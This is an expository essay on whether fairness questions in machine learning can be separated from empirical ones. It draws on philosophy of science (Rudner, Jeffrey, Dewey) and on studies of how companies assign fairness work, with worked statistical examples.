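This is the formula for a model's threshold, applied to a suspected case of unfairness instead of a post. Someone whose k is 4 should escalate whenever P is above 20%, and someone whose k is 1 should wait until P is above 50%.

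The analyst can't calculate P from the p-value alone, because P also depends on how likely a gap was before the check. A p of 0.11 does not mean an 11% chance of no gap, or an 89% chance of a real one. Suppose for simplicity that the real gap is either 0.04 or zero. A measured gap of 0.04 is then about 3.6 times as likely if the real gap is 0.04 as if it is zero. If one in ten earlier checks of similar models had found such a gap, P would be about 29%, and if three in ten had, it would be about 61%. A product owner with a k of 4 would escalate in both cases, and one with a k of 1 would escalate only in the second.

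### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. In *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956), he considers a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child has more to fear from a mistake than a veterinarian deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey. A scientist's single verdict that the vaccine was safe or unsafe could not suit both of them, but if the scientist gave them a probability, each could combine it with their own view of what was at stake.

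Several people can also use the same fairness check. One manager may be deciding whether to pay for another few hundred labels, and another whether to switch the model off, which would leave a lot of harassment unreviewed. A finding that there is a disparity might justify buying the labels but not switching off the model. If the analyst reports the estimate, the interval and, if possible, the probability of a real gap, each manager can apply a different k.

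Jeffrey was less sure of this solution than people often suppose. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, notes that Jeffrey presented it as the view his argument seemed to lead to, and thought it faced "great difficulties".

The proposal suits an audit better than the model being audited, because an audit can end with a number, while a model that removes posts has to decide which ones to remove. Johnson (2024) points out in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that most machine-learning programs in use classify cases as well as estimate probabilities, so the proposal could not make them value-free.

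Even when a program only estimates, people may treat its estimate as a decision. A guide from the developer of COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, places the tool in assessment, the first of five steps in managing a case. Practitioners then interpret the score and make a plan, which resembles Jeffrey's division of labor. But Johnson cites evidence that risk scores influence judges' rulings, often increasing sentencing disparities for marginalized groups. A product manager who sees a fairness report marked "p = 0.11" may likewise take it to mean there is no problem, whatever the analyst intended.

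In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but thinks his conclusion holds for scientists who advise policy makers. She argues partly from the form in which advisers must communicate their results. For instance, if a company's dashboard shows every fairness check as green, amber or red, its analysts cannot just report an interval, so they or whoever designed the dashboard must decide where amber begins.

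### Is a probability also something to accept?

Rudner had answered the proposal three years before Jeffrey published it. He argued that a scientist who concludes that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is p, and that accepting this second hypothesis also takes a value judgment.

According to Johnson, defenders of the value-free ideal reply that having a certain degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance, so there is no decision for values to influence. Their opponents answer that this is true only of ideal reasoners, who have a precise probability for everything, while real scientists have to construct their probabilities.

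In a fairness check, the opponents are clearly right about this. An analyst calculates that a standard error is 0.025, perhaps by assuming that the posts are independent, rather than simply finding themselves believing it. If a few prolific authors wrote many of the posts, a better calculation might give 0.035. The interval would then run from −0.029 to 0.109 and p would be about 0.25, so even the 20% test would find no disparity.

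This doesn't mean the analyst needs a moral opinion to choose between the two calculations. If posts by the same author resemble one another, 0.025 is the wrong figure no matter how bad it would be to miss a gap. The stakes matter instead when the analyst decides how much time to spend looking for such problems before releasing the result.

### Choices made during the research

In a 2000 paper, Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, quotes her view that scientists also take inductive risks when they accept data, methods and interpretations. If she is right, reporting an interval instead of a verdict removes only the last of several judgments. The analyst need not choose a significance level or a value for k, but has already chosen which groups to compare, which posts to sample and how to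 fit the regression.

An analyst who compares twenty independent pairs of groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model treats all the groups alike. A stricter test for each pair would prevent most false alarms but miss more real gaps. Comparing fewer groups would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss any gaps that affect people in the groups left out.

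A company that applies the same test to every group gives its smallest groups the least protection, unless it samples more of their posts. Suppose the standard error of 0.025 came from equal numbers of posts by each group. With a quarter as many posts from group B, the standard error would rise to about 0.040, and the difference would have to reach about 0.08 to be significant at the 5% level.

Facebook's method for estimating implied thresholds also requires the analyst to choose how wide a window of scores to use. A wide window includes more posts, which makes the estimate steadier, but a straight line may fit them less well. The original estimate might change like this:

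| Window | Estimated difference | Standard error | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.055 | 0.040 | −0.023 to 0.133 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 0.040 | 0.025 | −0.009 to 0.089 | 0.11 |
| Wide | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.004 to 0.066 | 0.03 |

Only the wide window gives a significant result at the 5% level. An analyst anxious not to miss unfairness might prefer it for that reason, which would be a value judgment and probably a bad way to choose a window. It would be better to pick the window with the smallest expected error. This is mostly a technical matter, though the usual measure, squared error, treats overestimating a gap and underestimating it as equally bad.

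Sterkenburg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward between a choice affecting things people value and values being somebody's reason for making it. Ward considers it almost trivial that choices involving inductive risk affect things people value. The size of the window will help or harm somebody whatever the analyst was thinking, but the analyst often doesn't need a value judgment to choose it.

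### Hedging the claim

The philosopher Gregor Betz offered another defense of the value-free ideal in 2013. He accepted that scientists take a risk when they make a bold claim on uncertain evidence, but argued that they can avoid that risk by weakening the claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. They can report a range, list their assumptions, or say only that the evidence leaves a possibility open.

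The analyst could write, "In this sample, with these labels, the estimated difference was between 0.035 and 0.055 in the three windows we tried, and two of the three intervals included zero." Readers can accept that sentence whether they worry more about missing a gap or about raising a false alarm. It also shows that the result depends on the window, which readers couldn't tell from a single interval.

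Hedging becomes harder as the number of choices grows. Ten choices with three reasonable options each produce 59,049 possible analyses. No manager will read them all, so the analyst has to select or summarize, and a summary can be misleading even if every number in it is correct. Betz's defense works well when only two or three choices make much difference to the result and the analyst knows which ones they are.

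A hedged claim also leaves the decision to somebody else. If the manager who receives it has no view about k and asks whether there is a problem, the analyst will probably end up making the judgment the hedging was meant to avoid.

### The debate about machine learning

Philosophers have since applied these arguments to building models as well as testing them. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because the people who design them make trade-offs that reflect values. Sterkenburg quotes Biddle's list of the stages where these trade-offs occur, from framing the problem and choosing data to deciding how much to disclose about the finished system.

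Karaca examines models that sort cases into two classes, such as good and bad credit risks. A bank can mistakenly turn away a customer who would have repaid or lend to one who will not. A bank that values taking financial risks will regard the first mistake as worse, while one that values security will regard the second as worse. Engineers build how heavily the bank weighs each mistake into the training process, so the same data can produce different models for different banks. Karaca concludes that social values help shape a model while it is being built, before anyone decides whether to accept it.

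But Karaca thinks that comparing a model's predictions with the labels in the test data is "purely epistemic", meaning that it concerns only what is true. Values affect which test data somebody chooses and whether users consider the model's performance good enough for their purpose. This supports the division between measuring a system and judging it, provided that people agree about the labels.

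Karaca also regards the reasons for choosing a performance metric as purely epistemic, which is less convincing. One metric Karaca discusses is the F1 score, which engineers often use when the cases they are looking for are rare:

F1 = 2·TP/(2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of true cases the model finds, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. Suppose 100 patients have cancer. A cautious model finds 60 of them and raises 10 false alarms, while a sensitive model finds 80 and raises 70. The cautious model has the better F1 score, 0.71 against 0.64. But if a missed cancer is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cautious model's errors are as bad as 170 false alarms and the sensitive model's are as bad as 150. F1 counts the two kinds of error equally, so an engineer who uses it to choose between these models has taken a position on how bad a missed cancer is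 compared with a false alarm.

Johnson's argument is broader. Any finite set of data is compatible with many general conclusions, so a learning program needs assumptions that go beyond the data. Defenders of the value-free ideal would allow only assumptions that promote epistemic values, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories. Following the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that nobody can draw a firm line between epistemic values and social ones. Whether to prefer simplicity in a particular case may depend on social considerations, and that preference can introduce social assumptions into the result.

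Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for women and men, after clinical trials that ignored average differences in their metabolism. Two decades later, researchers found that women were receiving nearly twice as much as they should, which left many of them unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson thinks researchers treated the male body as the standard partly because this kept things simple.

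The Ambien case shows how a seemingly neutral preference can hurt one group. But the assumption that women and men process the drug alike was also false, and researchers who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to test it. The case is therefore better evidence that scientists can neglect epistemic and social values at the same time than that the two are inseparable.

Sterkenburg thinks Johnson concludes too quickly that because assumptions are needed, social values must be involved. Engineers can adopt an assumption because they believe it is true of the problem. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits and based its design on a fact about images, which is that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is likely to be worth detecting elsewhere. If someone objects that no such assumption has an ultimate justification, Sterkenburg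 replies that social values would not provide one either.

Yet Sterkenburg agrees that values of some kind always enter in practice. LeCun's team trained the network to minimize squared error rather than the number of misread digits, because their method needed a measure of error that changes smoothly. Accuracy alone did not determine that choice, which was partly a matter of convenience. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience is the same kind of value as the social and ethical values that concern Johnson. He also largely sets aside the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument of this kind.

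Johnson treats a fairness criterion as one of the assumptions a program needs in order to learn from limited data. Sterkenburg suggests that it can instead be part of the goal, which somebody sets before the learning problem is fully defined. Then a product owner could choose the criterion and engineers could look for the best way to meet it. But he admits that defining a problem and solving it are hard to keep separate in real systems, where engineers may change the measure of error to make training possible.

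### Who has to supply the values

An engineer can get these values from somebody else, just as they can get a definition of harassment from somebody else. Rudner's argument implies that the evidence required should depend on how bad a mistake would be, but not that the person weighing the evidence should decide how bad it would be. In Karaca's example, the preference for risk or security is the bank's. The engineers must find out what it is and translate it into costs, but they don't have to share it.

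A company could therefore give its analysts a value for k, a significance level and a minimum sample size for each group before they start. The two questions would still not be fully separate in knowledge, but an analyst could apply the product owner's values correctly even while disagreeing with them.

This arrangement works only if the product owner knows what the system is for. Johnson compares two programs that detect people in images, one that switches on office lights and one in a self-driving car. Accuracy of 75% would be a nuisance in the office but lethal in the car. Without knowing where the program will run, an engineer cannot tell whether it is accurate enough, and an owner cannot give useful instructions.

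Instructions also cannot cover choices that nobody foresaw. An analyst who discovers halfway through that a few authors wrote many of the posts can ask the product owner whether to delay the report and collect a better sample. But the analyst can't ask about every technical detail, so they have to choose which ones might matter to somebody. Choosing well takes some understanding of who could be harmed and how, even if the owner makes the final decision.

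## Whether goals can be set before it is known what can be built

A product owner can tell engineers what the company values, but a sensible goal also depends on what must be given up to reach it. With a new machine-learning system, people learn much of this by building the system and trying it out. A goal set beforehand can therefore only be provisional, so the fairness question can't be fully settled before the empirical one.

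Suppose a platform decides in January that its system should remove 90% of harassing posts. In June the engineers report that their model can do this but will also remove 30 of every 1,000 harmless posts. By September they have a better model, which removes the same share of harassment but only 5 of every 1,000 harmless posts. Executives might reject the target in June and accept it in September without changing their minds about how bad harassment or wrongful removal is. In January they could not have known which of these tradeoffs they would face.

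The argument is weaker for familiar systems. A company replacing its fourth spam filter already knows roughly what a fifth could do.

### Fixing a ratio instead of a target

A defender of the split can reply that the platform set the wrong kind of goal. If it had fixed how bad each kind of error is relative to the other, instead of fixing a target, the target would have changed with the model. Suppose it decides in January that missing a harassing post is four times as bad as removing a harmless one. The table shows what each model could do at three thresholds with 200 harassing posts and 10,000 harmless ones.

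| Model | Share of harassment removed | Harassing posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Total cost (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 60% | 80 | 60 | 380 |
| June | 75% | 50 | 130 | 330 |
| June | 90% | 20 | 300 | 380 |
| September | 75% | 50 | 10 | 210 |
| September | 90% | 20 | 50 | 130 |
| September | 95% | 10 | 80 | 120 |

The platform should remove 75% of the harassment with the June model and 95% with the September model, so the 90% target was too high for the first and too low for the second. The engineers can work out both figures from the ratio, so the executives don't need to meet again.

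This reply shows that some apparent changes of goal are only recalculations, but it assumes that the ratio stays the same however many errors the system makes. If the system wrongly removes 300 posts instead of 50, people may start to avoid certain subjects, and each further error may do more harm than the earlier ones. The platform could replace the ratio with a schedule that counts each error more heavily as the number of errors rises. But to do this, its staff would have to imagine in January how users would react to a system that doesn't exist yet.

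### Values that people form when they see the options

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people work out the value of an end and the value of the means together, rather than starting with a complete goal and then looking for ways to achieve it.

In the first example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that could bridge it is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a fall would injure her seriously. There is also a hungry-looking bear on the other side. She concludes that getting to the lake isn't so attractive after all.

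Someone who wants to set the cost ratio in advance can accept all of this. The walker may have changed her target only because she learned that this trip was riskier than she expected, while still giving lakes and injury the same weights as before.

The second example is harder to accommodate because the weights given to different qualities change. A man buying a suit usually cares more about durability and cheapness than about style, but he needs this suit for interviews that could lead to a much better-paid job. He may decide that style matters more than usual, or that durability hardly matters because he will wear the suit only once. Dewey argued that people can't tell how much weight a quality deserves until they see it combined with other qualities in the options they have.

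The man may have had deeper priorities that stayed the same, such as how much he wanted the job, but he probably couldn't have written them down precisely enough for somebody else to choose the suit. A product owner who states a cost ratio before seeing any model is in a similar position.

Dewey accepted that deliberation has to take something for granted. It eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear", though a person can question that attachment on another occasion. A platform can therefore fix some limits, such as not scanning private messages, for the length of a project and reconsider them later.

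A ratio also cannot cover a harm that nobody foresaw. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025). One had led a team that built software to grade essays from one to six. The team began with the most prominent measure of accuracy in the research literature, and its model almost never gave a six. Some students wrote as many as 60 versions of an essay trying to get a perfect score. The team then switched to a measure that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of a six. A ratio between marking too high and marking too low would not have helped, because the harm came from how students reacted to a grade they could almost never get.

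The company can decide how much weight to give such a harm once it knows about it, but then it has set part of its goal after building the system.

### A project that kept changing what it predicted

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a project whose goal changed several times, but the people working on it didn't discuss what the changes meant for fairness. Their account draws on six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large US e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. One of the two researchers worked there as a data scientist, did more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes.

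The project was for a subsidiary, CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have bad credit or short credit histories. Car dealers pay for these details, known as leads. CarCorp's managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them, and the team tried several ways of turning this aim into something a model could predict:

| What the team wanted to know | Why it chose this | What went wrong |
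|---|---|---|
| Is this a good lead? | Dealers might leave if leads were poor | Staff disagreed about what "good" meant |
| Will a particular dealer finance this person? | A good lead brings a dealer business, and dealers have different approval rules | Few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp |
| What range is this person's credit score in? | Scores matter a great deal to dealers, and CarCorp had ranges for about 10% of its leads | Its sources used overlapping ranges, such as 476–525 and 451–500 |
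| Is the score above 500? | People above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, and two categories were easier to handle than many | The models did little better than a coin flip on people near 500 |

Most of these changes resulted from what data was available. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but it had no good way to persuade dealers to report which leads they approved. US law prevented it from getting exact credit scores without each person's consent. The figure of 500 came from market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth in the business.

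The project also depended on tools and money. Business analysts had found it hard to predict credit scores with traditional statistics and hoped machine learning would succeed. When it did poorly, the team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian. The data scientist said he couldn't know whether the data would help until the company had bought it, and the company decided against buying it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

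Two invented borrowers would fare differently depending on which system was built. One has a score of 480, but a local dealer has often lent to people like her. The other has a score of 520 but belongs to a group that dealers have tended to turn away. A system that matches people with dealers would send the first to the local dealer and might find nobody for the second. A system that looks for scores above 500 would reject the first and recommend the second.

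Passi and Barocas don't think either system is clearly fairer. Matching gives more people a chance of a loan, while the 500 rule might encourage dealers to consider people they would once have rejected. Choosing between these aims is a normative question, but the staff "did not explicitly debate the ethical implications" of what they were building. CarCorp switched from matching to the 500 rule because it lacked data about dealers and two categories made the credit scores easier to work with.

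Fixing a cost ratio in advance keeps the fairness question settled only if the target variable stays the same, and at CarCorp it changed. When the team was trying to match people with dealers, an error meant sending someone to a dealer who would refuse them. Under the 500 rule, an error meant putting someone with a score of 510 in the lower group. A ratio that weighed the first kind of error against a missed match would not apply to the second.

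The company stopped this project before it had a working model, so no borrower gained or lost from it. It was only one project, but Passi and Barocas write that they saw similar dynamics in several others at the company, and Guerdan and colleagues found them elsewhere. In one of their examples, a researcher wanted to predict health complications from diabetes and started with heart disease. When that proved hard to predict, the researcher switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the data already available. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the researcher would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

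Guerdan and colleagues also found that several data scientists had firm minimums for how well a model must predict, but were more flexible about whether it predicted the right thing. Such standards tend to push a project toward goals that are easy to predict, whether or not anyone prefers them.

A company could guard against this by requiring engineers to consult the product owner whenever they change the target variable. But it can be hard to recognize that the goal has changed. CarCorp's staff could see each new target as a better way of saying what they had always meant by lead quality.

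### How hard engineers look for a fairer model

Even when the goal and the target variable stay fixed, how much accuracy engineers must give up for fairness depends on how many models they try. Many models can be about equally accurate at a task and still make different mistakes, which researchers call model multiplicity. It arises partly because training involves chance. Engineers may train on a random subset of the data, for instance, and the program may process the examples in a random order.

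Suppose a bank tests two models on 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. The first wrongly refuses 20 people in group A and 60 in group B, while the second wrongly refuses 40 in each. Each model also wrongly approves 20 people in total, so both are 90% accurate. If the bank had trained only the first model, its engineers might have wrongly told the product owner that narrowing the gap between the groups would mean losing accuracy.

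This possibility matters in US discrimination law, under which a firm can be liable for refusing an alternative policy that would meet its business needs with less effect on a protected group. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because of model multiplicity, such an alternative almost always exists when an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that firms should make reasonable efforts to find it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies the same reasoning to COMPAS to dispute the claim that making risk scores fairer means releasing more future criminals. It also quotes the counterpoint that the most accurate algorithm is probably more accurate than the most accurate equitable one.

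Both claims can be true because the counterpoint is about the best model anyone could build, whereas a company usually has one of many fairly good ones. But when base rates differ, Chouldechova's equation constrains every imperfect model, however long the company searches.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for when to stop looking. A company first states what it costs to train another model, m, and how much it values each unit by which the gap between groups shrinks, v. It stops when

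v × (expected reduction in the gap from one more model) ≤ m

If a model costs $500 to train and the company values each percentage point of reduction in the gap at $10,000, it should stop training new ones once it expects the next to narrow the gap by 0.05 points or less. If it values each point at $100,000, it should continue until the expected gain falls to 0.005 points. In tests on public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

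A company therefore has to make a value judgment about v before it can say that it has searched enough, and that judgment may affect whether it finds a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The rule also covers only repeated use of one training procedure. Collecting different data might lead to a fairer model that no amount of retraining would have produced. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer and Raghavan, 2024) argues that definitions of such algorithms cannot be purely quantitative and have to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

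Lenders vary greatly in how thoroughly they search for fairer models. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in US lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Most of those who described a search said that their firms mainly removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1–2% of what the firm wanted. Two lenders with identical data could therefore reach different conclusions about how much performance they would lose by using a fairer model.

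The business side of each firm decided how much performance to give up for fairness, nearly always case by case. Some modelers would give up almost none. If the original model scored 0.5 on a measure of how well it separated people who default from people who repay, they would reject a fairer one that scored 0.49. One participant asked why a firm that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

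A product owner who hears that a fairer model would be 2% less accurate should ask how many models the engineers tried. If they tried only five, the owner may need to decide how much more searching to fund before judging whether the loss in accuracy is worth it.

### Methods that favor some goals over others

Technical choices can also affect which goals people pursue later. Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, argue that a method can promote values that had nothing to do with anyone's reasons for choosing it. Their main machine-learning example is risk scores in criminal sentencing. Some people think a sentence should reflect what the offender deserves, and others think it should protect the public from future crimes. Machine-learning tools make predictions, which serve the second purpose much better than the first.

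Once courts use software to predict crime, people are likely to ask whether it predicts better than judges do, and less likely to ask whether it is better at establishing what an offender deserves. Ratti and Russo think this happens even when the data are unbiased, regardless of which facts about the offender the software considers. They don't claim that the software forces anyone to adopt a view of punishment, since a judge can disregard the score.

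The argument applies less well to decisions about whether to hold someone before trial, because the court has not yet convicted the person and the punishment they deserve is not at issue. Under Facebook's framework, whether to use prediction in sentencing at all would be a product question, which somebody could settle before engineers start work. The example shows that choosing a method can mean favoring a moral view, but engineers need not be the ones who choose.

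The effect on later goals is harder to deal with in advance. A harassment team whose only tool removes posts may come to measure its success in removals and focus less on helping people block their harassers. If so, the team's later goals will partly reflect what its current system happens to do. Ratti and Russo argue plausibly that methods can have this kind of influence, but they reason from the aims a method serves and don't measure whether anyone's values changed.

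### Going back and forth

Bakalar and colleagues expected teams to return to the normative questions as products changed. Teams that do this can't settle the goal once and then build, as strict separation in time requires. They can still follow a looser order, in which someone with the authority to set a goal states it before each round of work and reconsiders it when the results come in. The normative and empirical questions remain distinct, and different people can still answer them.

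Teams can alternate between setting goals and learning what can be built and still keep fairness questions separate from empirical ones, but only if they notice when they are changing the goal. CarCorp's team revised its target repeatedly, but nobody seems to have asked whether people with scores below 500 should lose their chance of a loan. If someone had asked a manager, the company could have considered the change as a question of fairness and then either made it or rejected it.

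Revising goals can also become a way of excusing bad results. Suppose a platform decides in January that at most one in twenty of its removals may be wrongful, but in June one in twelve of its model's removals are. Raising the limit to one in twelve might be right if the staff have discovered that the old limit would mean leaving up most threats of violence, but not if they just want to launch in July. Even a provisional limit is useful, because anyone who wants to change it has to give a reason.

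## How fairness work is assigned inside organizations

A measurement that casts doubt on a goal is useful only if it reaches somebody who can change the goal. This happens automatically when the same person sets the goal and does the measuring. A company that gives the two tasks to different people has to arrange for the results to reach whoever can change the goal, and US regulators have been working on the same problem for more than forty years.

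### Assessing risks and managing them

A regulator deciding whether to ban a food additive has to find out how dangerous it is and decide how much danger to allow. By the late 1970s, US agencies were in bitter disputes over chemicals that might cause cancer, such as the sweetener saccharin. Critics suspected officials of letting the policy they wanted shape their reading of the science, and some proposed moving the scientific work to a central body outside the agencies. Congress asked for a study, which the National Research Council published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

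The committee that wrote it called the scientific task risk assessment and divided it into four steps:

1. Find out whether the substance can cause harm.
2. Estimate how the harm varies with the dose.
3. Estimate how much of the substance people take in.
4. Combine these into a description of the risk, including how uncertain it is.

Risk assessment estimates a risk, and risk management weighs it against costs, practicality and the law. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* urged agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between the two, so that nobody could pass off a political choice as a scientific finding. But after comparing agencies with different administrative arrangements, it advised against putting the tasks in separate institutions. Assessors need to know what decision their work is for, and managers need to understand how uncertain the estimates are.

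The committee also saw that the scientific half contained choices that science could not settle. Suppose a chemical gives tumors to 10% of rats at a dose of 1,000 units, and people take in one unit. If the risk is proportional to the dose, one person in 10,000 will get a tumor, but if small doses are harmless, nobody will. Even if the risk is proportional, a direct test at one unit would need about 30,000 rats for a 95% chance of seeing a single tumor. An assessor who assumes proportionality protects the public but may condemn a harmless product. The committee wanted agencies to settle such assumptions beforehand in written guidelines, much as a product owner might give an analyst a significance level before a fairness check. The Environmental Protection Agency issued guidelines on cancer risk in 1986, and the four steps became standard practice.

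By the 1990s there was a different complaint, that agencies could produce a technically careful assessment that the people affected rejected because it did not address their concerns. Families near an incinerator might worry about their children or the fish they catch, while the assessment covered the average adult's risk of cancer. The National Research Council's 1996 report *Understanding Risk* objected to treating the description of a risk as a summary that experts write for officials at the end. It proposed that officials, scientists and affected people discuss from the start which questions to study, and return to that discussion as results come in.

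So the regulators' distinction between the two questions lasted, but the idea of a single handover from scientists to officials did not. Both reports are advice from expert committees, not tests of which arrangement produces better decisions. Also, the head of a federal agency who makes a value choice has a public mandate, because that person answers to Congress and the courts, while a product owner's mandate comes only from the company.

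### Reasons for and against dividing the work

One reason to divide fairness work is that few people are good at all of it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle "responsible AI", a term that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. It describes practitioners who tried to make a model fair by deleting people's sex from the data, and others who ran every fairness metric in a software package without understanding them. Policy and legal staff struggle to turn principles into instructions an engineer can follow. Lack of knowledge was also one reason LinkedIn relieved its engineers of decisions about trade-offs.

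A second reason is legitimacy, since engineers who settle value questions alone will tend to apply their own values, which may be unusual. Deng and colleagues cite a survey by Jakesch and others in which AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public leaned toward safety and privacy. This is a good argument against leaving the choice to engineers, but it doesn't show that executives or policy staff are any more representative.

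Dividing the work can also make a company more consistent. If every product team chooses its own fairness standard, the same person may be subject to equal error rates in one product and predictive parity in another, for no reason anyone could explain to them.

The main argument against dividing the work is that some questions can be left with neither group responsible for them. Everyone may see that a system could hurt people and assume that somebody else is dealing with it. Someone may also answer a value question without recognizing it as one, as staff seem to have done on the car-loan project that Passi and Barocas studied. Dividing the work makes this more likely if engineers learn that value questions are not their job, because they may then stop looking for them.

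### Harm as somebody else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects, and found many questions that nobody took responsibility for. Software engineers usually divide a large program into self-contained modules so that someone can work on one without understanding the others. Widder and Nafus argue that developers divide responsibility in the same way. The people they interviewed readily agreed that AI could do harm, but nearly always saw preventing it as the job of someone outside their own team.

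One engineer built machine-translation demonstrations from existing components. He didn't expect anyone to check their output for bias, assumed the next engineer would know about the problem, and thought the client who put the service into use was ultimately responsible. A researcher who worked on general methods compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. A technical lead at a firm that sold virtual-reality services to the defense industry was glad that program managers dealt with customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

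Dividing the work also sent questions to people badly placed to answer them. At one company, engineers usually filled in the ethics assessments. A researcher who spent his time talking to customers thought he might do it better, but it was not his role. An engineer working on a body scanner had to answer questions about the wider business and felt he was overstepping his authority. Some teams gave the forms to contractors.

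In another case, a client asked a company for what it called object tracking. An engineer who looked through the client's videos saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night, and realized the software would report them for taking breaks. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who had looked at the footage. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they put it off until the client lost interest. Her technical work put her in the best position to notice the ethical question, but she seems to have had no ordinary way to raise it, and the company never decided whether to do this kind of work.

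These interviews show that developers think this way, but not how often, and they included no comparison group of developers working without such divisions. Much of the evidence also concerns chains of separate firms. Someone who writes a free software library may have no way to find out who uses it, whereas a company that splits fairness work between two of its own teams can tell one of them to answer a question. Some complaints had little to do with modules. One developer said he had no time set aside for responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

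### Why engineers found lawyers easier to work with

A better test of the split compares two groups that are both separate from the engineers. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues conducted interviews in 2022 with 11 practitioners who built recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or jobs that people see. The practitioners worked at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 dealt with a legal team and a fairness team, and they strongly preferred the legal team.

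The legal team joined while engineers were still getting their data, and told them which personal characteristics they could not use. One engineer said of the lawyers, "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no'", and added that their reasons were clear too. Fairness teams usually arrived after the model had been deployed to users. Their comments sometimes concerned an outdated design or used terms from psychology and communication that engineers didn't know. Most of the practitioners could decide whether to act on the fairness team's advice. One said his team would normally remove a single feature if the fairness team asked, but a request involving a lot of work would need a broader discussion.

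Engineers did not have the same trouble with the lawyers, who were also a separate team, so separation alone does not explain why cooperation failed. The comparison suggests that when a separate team joins, how clearly it gives its advice and whether anyone has to follow it matter more. But the two teams also dealt with different kinds of questions. The law often supplies a yes-or-no answer to "May we use members' religion?", but there is no such answer to "How much attention should new sellers get at the expense of popular ones?" Yan and colleagues acknowledge that fairness rules as firm as legal ones may be impossible to apply in practice, so a fairness team that copied the lawyers' manner might give clear advice that is wrong.

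Fairness teams also arrived late for a technical reason. Engineers can't be sure how people will respond to recommendations until people see them, so some unfairness appears only after launch. That is a reason to measure again later, but it doesn't explain why nobody from the fairness team helped decide beforehand whose interests the system should serve.

In the meantime, engineers decided many fairness questions themselves. They often favored one group of users over another, and one engineer complained that there was no standard procedure for doing so. In a typical project they wrote more than five new fairness metrics, mostly from experience and intuition. One practitioner's fairness concerns included products that government subsidies had made artificially cheap, and the platform ranked these products lower. Whether that ranking is fair is a question about trade policy as much as about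 recommendations. Engineers still made value choices despite the separate fairness team, because the team wasn't there when the choices came up.

Yan and colleagues spoke only to technical staff, so their study lacks the views of the fairness teams, who might say that they had asked to join earlier or that engineers ignored clear advice. Every practitioner in the study spent 10% or less of their working hours on fairness, and reorganizing teams would not make up for so little time.

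### Teams that interpret fairness themselves

If fairness requirements were neglected mainly because the work is divided, technical staff who interpret the requirements themselves should neglect them less. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners, most of them in teams of 4 to 12 people, about projects in 23 countries. Nine said that technical staff and other experts in the field interpreted fairness requirements, seven named cross-functional teams, and four named managers.

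Sixteen of the 26 practitioners left fairness out when they weighed a model's performance, usability and deadlines, and 16 put new features ahead of it. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Ten said their organizations had no official record of fairness requirements, and some of them relied on what people said in meetings. Another practitioner said, "we didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade off". But without a requirement, the team had accepted whatever distribution of errors training the model produced.

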